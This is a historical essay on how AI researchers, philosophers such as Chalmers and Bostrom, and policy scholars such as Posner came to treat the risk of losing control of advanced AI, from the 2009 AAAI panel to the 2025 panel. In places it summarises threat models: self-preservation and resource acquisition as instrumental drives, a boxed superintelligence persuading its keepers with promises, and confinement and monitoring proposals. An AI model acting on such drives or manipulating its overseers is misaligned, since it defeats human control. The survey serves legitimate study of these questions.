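In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this way of writing "boundary-work". Scientists do boundary-work when they distinguish their own activity from someone else's by attributing to science qualities that the other activity lacks. One of Gieryn's examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science as practical and based on experiment when distinguishing it from religion, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when distinguishing it from engineering. Both descriptions had some truth in them, but Tyndall picked the one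 that suited the rival. Gieryn argued that scientists draw such lines to win authority and resources, exclude competitors, and protect their work from outside interference.

AI researchers had an interest of the last kind. Five years after the panel, Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether anxiety about losing control of AI, which some people considered premature or mistaken, might slow or stop research that would benefit humanity. Researchers with that concern have a motive to treat anxious people as not worth consulting, even if they don't intend to mislead anyone.

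Boundary-work can be justified, as it is when astronomers separate their field from astrology. In this case, however, the boundary divided people within the same field. Good was a statistician who had helped to build some of the first computers, Omohundro had been a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois, and McAllester was on the panel. Anyone who read the interim report without knowing this would have thought that concern came from novels and films, and would have had no reason to look for the computer scientists' version of the argument.

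The attempt to calm the public also went badly. On 25 July 2009, ten days after the presentation in Pasadena, the *New York Times* covered the study under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the article among its press coverage.

### The comparison with recombinant DNA

The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman admired the biologists' sense of responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as theirs. But they insisted that the two meetings were otherwise different. The biologists had to deal urgently with a rapid series of discoveries and met during a moratorium on some of the research, while AI researchers had no sudden breakthrough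 to respond to.

The two fields also differed in who raised the alarm. In 1974, biologists warned about experiments that they and their colleagues were about to do, so the people who understood the work best were also the people who were worried. Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, that the warnings in AI came from outside and struck the members as alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

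By then Selman drew a different contrast with 1975. In 2009 the chairs had explained why their field did not need to act like the biologists, but Selman was now explaining why it would struggle to do so even if researchers wanted to. Recombinant DNA had posed immediate risks to laboratory workers and the population, and physical containment and a ban on certain experiments did much to reduce them. AI had no equivalent remedy. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed, or autonomous control, which driverless cars need.

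The first version of the contrast was accurate about the state of AI in 2009, but it assumes that a field can wait to work on safety until progress becomes fast. Waiting is sensible if safety measures can be developed quickly, as laboratory containment was, but if people need decades to learn how to control an advanced system, the best time to begin is while progress is slow.

### What AI researchers were trained to judge

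Horvitz and Mitchell, in *Scientific Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote AAAI's definition of the field as the scientific study of "the mechanisms underlying thought and intelligent behavior and their embodiment in machines". AI researchers develop methods for learning from data, representing knowledge, reasoning and planning. In 2009 this work gave them detailed knowledge of what machines could not yet do. Selman explains in his slides that robots could not really see or hear, and that even the self-driving car Stanley drove around "blind". Researchers had therefore designed many of their methods, he says, on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the surroundings.

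They also knew that researchers had several times promised too much, and that a loss of confidence known as an AI winter had followed. AAAI (2025), the report of a later presidential panel, recounts that other computer scientists were often sceptical of the field, and that many people who worked on machine learning avoided the term "artificial intelligence". Researchers who had seen several confident predictions fail had good reason to doubt the next one.

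Their training helped less with the rest of the problem, and it did not even make them good at forecasting AI. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but by Selman's account many researchers had moved away from them and did not anticipate the networks' success. The networks had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. A specialist who knew why neural networks were disappointing in 1995 could easily be more wrong about 2015 than an outsider who extrapolated the price of computer chips.

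A doctorate in AI also involved little study of how firms compete, how states respond to a new weapon, or how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss. Medical researchers have to submit experiments on people to an ethics board, but AAAI notes that AI research has rarely gone through such review. The 2009 panel recognised some of these limits and recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to study how people respond to machines that display emotion. The interim report contains no similar recommendation for the loss of control.

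AI researchers could run a program and measure its errors, so they had excellent feedback on whether it worked, but they had none on whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves. Their confidence about the first question could easily have carried over to the second, and Kahneman and Klein's finding about confidence suggests they would not have noticed.

### Asking researchers one at a time

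A panel's summary does not show what individual members thought. Alexander Kruel, a blogger with no academic post, sought individual researchers' views by writing to them. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates his interviews to 2011–2013, and LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 names. Most are AI researchers, including Nils Nilsson, Michael Littman and Shane Legg, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman also took part. Kruel explained in his emails that he wanted to estimate "the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI".

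He asked them by what year they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also asked how likely such a system was to improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years. Finally, he asked how important it was to study the risks before building one, and how likely human extinction would be if somebody built one without proof that it was safe.

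Kruel chose his interviewees informally and changed the questions along the way, so nobody can use the interviews to estimate what percentage of the field knew the argument. Awareness clearly varied a lot. One professor told him the subject was important and he would now look into it, which suggests he had not done so before. Others had known the argument for years.

Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, belonged to the second group. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2027. He estimated the chance of extinction by imagining a system that has long-term goals (probability 0.1), that nobody has socialised (0.1), that finds spare computing power on the internet (0.9), that has aims fatal to people (0.5), and that has no equally capable rivals (0.1). The product is 0.00045, which he rounded up to about 0.001 to allow for other scenarios. He then questioned this method,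 because listing more and more conditions that must all hold will always produce a small number, and he wondered whether he had found so many because he was looking for reasons to lower the figure. He thought researchers' awareness of the risk had recently risen to about the right level, but that almost no one was working on safety.

The first three respondents, Brandon Rohrer, Tim Finin and Pat Hayes, gave reassuring answers, but some readers of the blog were not persuaded. One thought that Hayes had missed the point of several questions. Another discounted the answers because the respondents worked on "narrow" AI, which he considered a different subject from general AI with a misleadingly similar name. This worried reader was doing boundary-work, as the panel had when it placed worried people outside the field. By contrast, *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, from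 IIIM, a research institute in Reykjavik, presents the replies of John Laird and Kristinn Thórisson as experts' help in dispelling misconceptions.

Alexander's collection of 2015 was a response to journalists who claimed that real AI researchers were not worried, and who often cited Andrew Ng, another member of the 2009 panel. He restricted it to full professors with highly cited papers and to respected scientists in industry. Besides Turing and Good, it has ten names:

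- Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, who compared the control of AI to the containment problem in nuclear fusion and expected it to become central to the field.
- Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, who thought that future AI systems "will not be under our control".
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who expected the risks to become practically important after human-level AI arrived in the mid-2020s.
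- McAllester, Omohundro, Hans Moravec, Murray Shanahan, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Andrew Davison.

Alexander selected these people for their views, so the list cannot show how common such views were. They also disagreed with one another. Moravec, for example, expected intelligent robots to replace humanity and welcomed them as its heirs rather than urging caution. But the list refutes the claim that nobody competent in AI took the risk seriously. Alexander also argued that the sceptics and the advocates of work on the risk were closer than they looked. In his account, the sceptics mostly said that human-level AI was far away and that banning AI research would be foolish, and the leading advocates agreed with both points.

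### How opinion changed

Selman wrote that the mood in 2009 was that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Programs could now recognise what was in an image or a recording, and researchers could combine that ability with older methods for planning and reasoning. He also mentioned the arrival of large engineering teams and strong commercial interest from companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu.

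All of these reasons concern speed, and Selman mentioned no new argument about the aims of AI systems or the difficulty of controlling them. This supports the view that the scepticism of 2009 was mostly about timing, and that the panel had no separate objection to the rest of the case. Selman added that researchers had reached no consensus on what to do, and suggested building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs that monitor them.

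Horvitz responded by persuading Stanford University in 2014 to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which appoints a new panel every five years. In his plan for the study, he now treated the loss of control as an open question. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might arise and what research could make them less likely, though he still expected delays in putting useful AI to work to matter more. The first panel had 17 members, including specialists in law and economics. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". This time the panel gave a reason: nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals, or was likely to in the near future. It also observed that each application needed years of specialised research, but this is no longer true of a great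 many tasks because of general-purpose AI models.

The 2009 panel's ranking of the problems has a good defence. Nobody then had a system general enough to escape anyone's control, so researchers would have had little to experiment on. Demski pointed out that designing a safe system depends on knowing how to build a system in the first place. The panel's nearer-term worries have also held up. Horvitz and Selman warned that criminals and hostile governments might use malicious software that learns about its victims and then secretly acts against them, although they knew of no such case. By 2025 AAAI was describing romance scams in which software changes the scammer's face during a video call. The panel also asked for systems that could explain their reasoning, which researchers still want. Finally, AI researchers had repeatedly lost credibility by making grand predictions, and they would have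 risked losing more by announcing a distant catastrophe.

This defence justifies spending most of the effort on nearer problems, but it does not justify telling the public that the distant ones were unlikely. The slow progress of AI supported only the claim that they would not arise for several decades.

### The 2025 panel

Opinion among AAAI's leaders changed unevenly. In 2023, nineteen past, present and incoming presidents of AAAI, including Horvitz, Selman and Hayes, signed an open letter on the promise and risks of AI that mentioned errors, bias, privacy, misuse and jobs, but not the loss of control. Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues wrote in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024) that the next several decades "may well be a turning point for humanity". Three of the paper's four authors had been on the 2009 panel.

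Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, assembled a new panel in 2024, and seven of its members had also served on the 2008–09 panel. The new panel's 17-chapter report came out in March 2025. This time the association also surveyed its wider community. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate laboratory, about a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America.

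Several questions dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with the breadth of human abilities. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A person can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still worry about AGI itself. Seventy per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms existed, but 82% wanted any AGI that private companies developed to be under public control. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 77% gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. The survey predates the AI systems of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

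In the part on safety, 75% of respondents named misinformation among the most pressing ethical challenges and 58.75% named privacy. About 56% thought researchers who study present harms and those who study long-term risks should coordinate more. Judging by the decimals, probably only around 160 people answered this part. They had chosen the topic themselves, so they were probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

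The chapter on ethics and safety differs greatly from the interim report of 2009. The chapter's chairs were Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Stuart Russell, who had been on Alexander's list. They set out the argument for concern in full and think it very likely that AI systems will pursue the wrong objectives. They describe self-preservation and acquiring resources as "logical necessities" for almost any objective, which goes further than Omohundro, who thought that designers could counteract such drives. They also consider current methods of aligning AI with human wishes extremely brittle. Both researchers have known views and do not speak for every AAAI member, but AAAI published these concerns in a main chapter, whereas its earlier panel had treated them largely as a matter for futurists and novelists.

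Conitzer and Russell no longer assume that the subject belongs to computer science. They write that it is not always clear whether computer scientists or people in other disciplines should deal with these questions. Among survey respondents, 85.5% favoured a multidisciplinary approach to safety. Conitzer and Russell also write that computer scientists came to the subject late because, after the AI winters, researchers had learned not to speculate about the future and left that to others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

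## Philosophy: Chalmers's 2010 paper and the Oxford and Cambridge institutes

Computer scientists may have left speculation about the future to philosophers, as Conitzer and Russell suggest, but around 2010 hardly any philosophers had taken it up. David Chalmers, already famous for his work on consciousness, was one of the few who had. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) recast Good's intelligence explosion as an argument with numbered premises, so anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong.

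Chalmers wrote that the subject had not interested philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, though one might expect it to. Good's article had made little impression on other academics, and the later discussion had mostly taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the Singularity Institute. He guessed that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off. He listed the exceptions he knew of in a single footnote. One was Nick Bostrom, who had argued in the journal *Futures* that machines had a substantial probability of outsmarting humans within fifty years. In the same journal, Bostrom's *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* replied to five commentators, one of whom agreed that the possibility deserved serious attention.

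Chalmers also came to the subject from outside philosophy. Chalmers (2012) recalled in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he began thinking about it in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in an AI laboratory, and found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He had already defended the idea on Australian television in 1996. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit led to the paper. His support was therefore only partly independent of the Singularity Institute's, so it carries less weight under Goldman's view of agreement among experts.

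### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
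4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line of the argument also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would have made the conclusion almost trivial. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

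Chalmers gave two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts follow laws, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it much faster by using theirs. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, which let him set aside the objection, held by some philosophers, notably John Searle, that a perfect simulation of a brain might still understand nothing. He argued that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood or felt anything.

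In Chalmers's argument, the step to AI+ relies on "extendible methods", which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily use it to create greater intelligence. Brain simulation has a similar limit, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Ordinary programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution do not have this limit, and Chalmers expected at least one of them to work, or brain simulations to help people find an extendible method that did.

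The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Yudkowsky's *k* raised the same issue, and nobody could measure either *k* or the size of these gains. Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He thought a relatively small difference in ability had separated designing a computer from designing nothing of importance. One comparison between individuals is weak evidence for a claim about dozens of generations of machines.

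Many critics doubt that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, so Chalmers also restated the argument without referring to intelligence. He assumed only that there is some capacity, *G*, such as programming ability, that systems can use to create other systems with more of it, and another capacity, *H*, that people care about and that rises with *G*. Critics can then assess the argument separately for each *H*. Chalmers found it more plausible that scientific ability would rise with *G* than that the capacity to be happy would.

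Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people or machines would choose not to create one. He discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, who agreed that their government would not prevent the creation of AI+, because a foreign power might then create it first. Although Chalmers had analysed intelligence carefully, he found that the outcome might depend mainly on how governments behave.

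### What Chalmers said about the danger

About ten pages of the paper concern how to get a good outcome. Like Yudkowsky, Chalmers thought that an indifferent system could be as fatal as a hostile one. His example was a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence.

Chalmers connected this to a centuries-old philosophical debate. David Hume thought that a being could be perfectly rational and have any values at all, while Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" with it. On Hume's view, designers have to put good values into the system themselves. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain, and he pointed out that the debate might now have enormous practical consequences.

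As a precaution, he proposed developing the first systems inside simulated worlds and studying them there. He explained that this could not contain a superintelligence, because a system is useful only if people can observe it, and observing it may let it influence them. A superintelligence that could talk to its keepers would know what to promise them, such as cures for diseases that were killing people. He recommended the method only for the early stages.

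Chalmers referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document on the Singularity Institute's website, which he said covered most of the issues about machine values in much more depth. So the most detailed work a leading philosopher could recommend came from the organisation whose competence Karnofsky was trying to judge.

Chalmers wanted philosophers to work on the nature of intelligence, its relation to value, and whether a person could survive being copied into a computer. He needed evidence from scientists on whether brain simulation was feasible and which abilities increase together. He asked opponents of the argument where they thought it failed, and asked its supporters to show that nothing would prevent the outcome it predicted.

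### The symposium of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, devoted two special issues to replies. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) traces the project to a conversation with Chalmers at a party during a consciousness conference in Tucson. The 26 articles had 28 authors: nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, two writers, a researcher from the Singularity Institute, and one person each from economics, neuroscience, physics, psychology, psychiatry, mathematics, cybernetics and cultural studies.

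By Chalmers's count, about fifteen articles endorsed the idea of an intelligence explosion or treated it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. The editor had invited many of the contributors, so these figures do not show what any discipline thought. The choice of subjects is more informative:

| Main subject | Articles |
|---|---|
| Whether an intelligence explosion, or AI itself, will happen | about 12 |
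| How to handle an intelligence explosion | 3 |
| What it would be like | 3 |
| Consciousness | 3 |
| Personal identity | 3 |
| Links with science fiction and theology | 2 |

Most of the sceptics disputed the claim that human-level AI is coming. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, responding to Chalmers in *The singularity* (2012), denied that the brain works by computation. Francis Heylighen, who studies cybernetics, argued that intelligence is inseparable from a body and its surroundings. Chalmers replied that engineers could build robots with bodies, or simulate the surroundings as well as the brain.

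The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation, which sorts machines into classes by the problems they can solve in principle. He claimed that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher class, so AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same class despite their large differences in intelligence. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument needed only a small extension to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would then find new methods.

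Chalmers had hoped to make his opponents say which premise they rejected, and he thought he had partly succeeded. Of the seven wholehearted sceptics, three engaged with his arguments in detail and four expressed doubt without really addressing them. He was mildly disappointed that nobody concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the argument might depend largely on it. Awret reports, however, that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander raised the possibility of diminishing returns.

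Only three articles dealt mainly with managing the danger, and none of them was by a philosopher:

- Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would watch for attempts to build anything stronger until people understood the risks better. Chalmers feared that a nanny would take longer to build than an ordinary system of the same ability, and would be obsolete on arrival.
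- The economist Robin Hanson wanted to rely on law and contracts, as older generations do with younger ones. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer much more powerful machines, or that the machines would have much reason to respect human law.
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, analysed how to confine an AI system and linked the task to a problem in computer security from 1973. He thought that nobody should ever release such a system. Chalmers expected somebody to build an unconfined one eventually, and preferred that the first be benign.

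The philosophers wrote mostly about consciousness, identity, and whether AI or an intelligence explosion was possible, as one might expect in a journal about consciousness. Still, nine philosophers had read a paper that discussed human extinction, and none of them wrote mainly about that. Daniel Dennett thought people's dependence on the internet was a more important topic, and McDermott said the same of environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers replied that the world has enough people for several important topics. He wrote that if there was even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it.

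### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. Its initial funding came from James Martin, who was also funding a new school at the university for research on the problems of the century. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member, tells the institute's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that the account is not unbiased.

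The institute brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, but for years it was tiny and did little academic research on AI. Early on, it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The European Union funded its first major project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, and Sandberg recalls doing less relevant research to bring in money. AI became central to the institute's work only around 2011, after one chapter of a book on existential risk that Bostrom had begun in 2009 kept growing. The chapter became *Superintelligence*, whose reception changed Karnofsky's mind. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, so when Karnofsky was looking for academic experts, the most obvious place to find them was only starting to hire them.

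Martin's school, the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors provided a little over £4 million up to 2016, for all the institute's subjects. Amlin wanted research on whether insurers shared a risk because they all used the same imperfect models of catastrophe, a topic only indirectly connected to the institute's main interests. Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018 to create the expertise he had failed to find. The second grant was the largest that Oxford's philosophy faculty had ever received.

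The philosophy faculty housed the institute and controlled its hiring. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy, which is a serious handicap for a subject that depends on computer science and politics. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. An administrator named the work of reading and writing that many emails "the Oxford" and used it as a unit. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

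In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. The faculty declined to renew the remaining contracts in late 2023, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames bureaucracy above all, but concedes that he and his colleagues neglected university politics and several times misjudged how people would receive their messages. The institute had plenty of money and about forty staff at its peak, but its position was weak because it was never a department and could not decide its own future.

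### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded Cambridge's centre in 2012, according to the South China Morning Post. Tallinn had argued with Karnofsky a year earlier. Rees's involvement was unexpected because, as Burden and colleagues note, his 2003 book *Our Final Century* had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. He evidently thought the risks deserved study even though he rejected Vinge and Kurzweil's forecasts.

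The founders hoped to attract "world class minds from a variety of disciplines", according to the University of Cambridge. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* lists early advisers including a geneticist, a physicist and a statistician who specialised in the public understanding of risk, as well as Bostrom and Chalmers. The Oxford institute's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the Cambridge centre's first executive director, so the two institutes drew on many of the same people.

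The centre's programme covered AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology, nuclear war and extreme climate change. Maclean's, a Canadian magazine, announced it under the headline "Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines", although one of the three had helped to create Skype. The founders said on their website that the seriousness of the risks was difficult to assess, which they considered a cause for concern in itself. The centre has also received money from sympathetic donors, including more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

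It became more secure within its university than the Oxford institute did. In November 2023 it became one of the founding centres of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, as CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) reports.

### Machine ethics

Some philosophers were already working with computer scientists on moral behaviour in machines. Two books defined their field, machine ethics: *Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, and *Machine Ethics* (2011), a collection edited by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. Machine ethics sounds like the field a minister should consult about value alignment.

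Wallach and Allen distinguished two ways of building a machine that takes moral considerations into account. In a top-down design, programmers turn an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, into rules. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples or experience, somewhat as a child does. They expected the best systems to combine the two.

The Andersons, for example, considered cases in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or challenge it. They scored each option by how far it satisfied or violated the duties to do good, avoid harm and respect the patient's autonomy, and gave a learning program an ethicist's verdicts. The program produced a rule that the health worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or seriously violate the duty to do good.

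Researchers working on such systems had little reason to study catastrophe. They wanted to improve the behavior of care robots, financial software and military drones, which people were already building or planning. A bad decision by one of these machines might kill somebody, but its owners could switch it off and correct it. A few authors looked further ahead, including J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about self-improving machines in the Andersons' collection.

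Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, a colleague at the Singularity Institute, argued in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that the field's methods would fail for a superintelligence. They imagined an unstoppable genie who promises to return in fifty years and precisely enforce, throughout the universe, whatever moral principles people give it. No existing theory seems safe to hand over. Told to maximise pleasure, the genie might replace people with whatever feels the most pleasure per unit of matter, and told to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. Learning from examples carries a similar risk, because a machine can learn a rule that fits every example its teachers thought of but differs from what they meant everywhere else.

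Muehlhauser and Helm showed that a theory in machine ethics must do more than give good answers in ordinary cases if it is to guide a machine powerful enough to create extraordinary ones. Their argument assumes that the machine applies its principle literally and without limit. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and usually understand what people mean by an instruction, so such literalism now looks less likely. But a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

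### What philosophers can and cannot settle

Bostrom's work shows how much philosophers can contribute by making concepts precise. He defined intelligence as something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and proposed the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence in this sense is compatible with any goal. The thesis challenges the common assumption that a truly intelligent machine would be too wise to pursue a stupid goal.

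He illustrated the danger with a superintelligence that turns the Earth into a factory to make as many paperclips as possible. Burden and colleagues also describe his argument that asking for only a million paperclips might not solve the problem, because the machine could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly and might turn the planet into a device for recounting them. The example is deliberately absurd, but it shows that a system with a modest-sounding goal can still take extreme actions.

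None of this shows that anyone will build such a machine. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones a particular training method is likely to produce. Chalmers could show that his conclusion follows from his premises, but whether the premises are true depends on neuroscience, computer engineering, economics and politics.

Many AI researchers dismissed *Superintelligence* and similar work as just philosophy. This is a weak objection to the argument itself, because an argument's validity does not depend on who makes it, and someone who rejects the conclusion still has to find a false premise or a bad inference. The 2009 AAAI panel had published no such refutation. The objection is stronger against the probabilities that people attach to the argument, because colleagues quickly point out a philosopher's logical mistakes, but nothing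 in a philosopher's ordinary work corrects a poor estimate of how fast computers will improve.

Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that members of the Oxford institute responded by regularly attending AI conferences and publishing there. Reviewers at these conferences could judge the institute's technical work, but they had no special expertise in international politics or the value of future lives.

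### Thorstad and the recent literature

The philosopher David Thorstad, who had worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, eventually gave the proportionality thesis the scrutiny that Chalmers had wanted. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a 2022 working paper that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2024, he argued that an intelligence explosion requires implausibly fast and lasting growth. Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so later progress takes more work. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Growth can also stall when one slow component holds up the rest or when engineers reach physical limits. And exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

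Thorstad's paper puts the burden of proof back on supporters of the intelligence explosion, who had offered much less evidence for rapid growth than he offered against it. His case is not decisive. Chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers, and if AI systems can do the research, their number can grow far faster than the number of trained people. Whether that growth would be fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of the research is an empirical question, and Thorstad's best evidence comes from economics and computer engineering. Slow progress would not rule out catastrophe either, since people could also lose control of systems that improved over decades.

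*Philosophical Studies*, one of the discipline's leading journals, has since published a good deal on AI safety. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) uses decision theory to test whether drives like those Omohundro described follow from almost any goal. Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires tend to protect those desires and keep their options open, but that this tendency only weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe.

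Some papers from 2025 cover a wider set of problems. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, might build up until civilisation collapses, without any sudden takeover. In *Misalignment or Misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that misaligned AI poses catastrophic risks, but that many techniques for making AI do what people want would also make it more useful to people who want to cause a catastrophe. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims ask whether confining, monitoring and deceiving AI systems for safety would wrong them if they had interests.

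These authors test one another's premises in refereed journals, which almost no philosophers did in 2010, when Chalmers's paper appeared. They still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and their training gives them no special way to find out.

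## Policy studies and risk analysis: Posner's "Catastrophe" and what followed

Risk analysts estimate the odds of disasters, and policy scholars work out what governments should do about them, so a minister might expect them to have expertise that philosophers lack. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and prominent legal scholar who helped to found the economic analysis of law, tried to apply their methods to disasters that could end civilisation or kill everyone. He surveyed these disasters and asked why lawyers, economists and scientists paid them so little attention.

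### Posner on AI

Posner gave AI little space. In *The Big One* (2007), a long review of the book, the law professor Edward Parson writes that Posner examined four risks in detail (asteroid strikes, an accident in a particle collider, climate change and bioterrorism) but set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* describes him as discussing AI "at some length" and quotes the passages. In them, Posner expects robots with more than human intelligence, perhaps within decades, and warns that they might care as little for people as people do for other primates. He adds that a robot need not be conscious to be destructive. The two accounts are compatible, since Posner described the danger vividly but left it out of his calculations.

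MIRI found the passages interesting partly because Posner seemed not to have read Good, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. He appeared to know only one earlier writer on the subject, Kurzweil. Goldman thought independent agreement should carry weight, but Posner's reasoning differed from that of the writers he seemed not to have read. He imagined machines that become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species. Omohundro's argument does not require this. Posner therefore lent some support to the conclusion but hardly any to the main argument for it.

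The investor who blogs as Peter (2005) was disappointed that Posner wrote so little about AI in *Catastrophe*, and guessed that Posner saw it as a problem for engineers rather than lawyers. If so, Posner treated AI much as he thought lawyers treated catastrophes in general, as a problem for other fields.

### Why the professions looked away

Posner's explanations were partly psychological. People judge how likely an event is by how often it has happened, and they struggle to take unprecedented events seriously. Films have shown people what an asteroid strike or a robot uprising might look like, but not how likely either is. The risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff, reviewing the book in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), noted with approval that Posner did not call people irrational for this. Posner thought that mental capacity is limited and that people need something to direct their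 attention.

Other reasons had to do with incentives. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) argued that politicians with short terms have little to gain from preventing a disaster that will probably not happen while they are in office. Protection against an asteroid is also what economists call a global public good. It would benefit every country, including those that had not paid for it, so each has a reason to let others pay.

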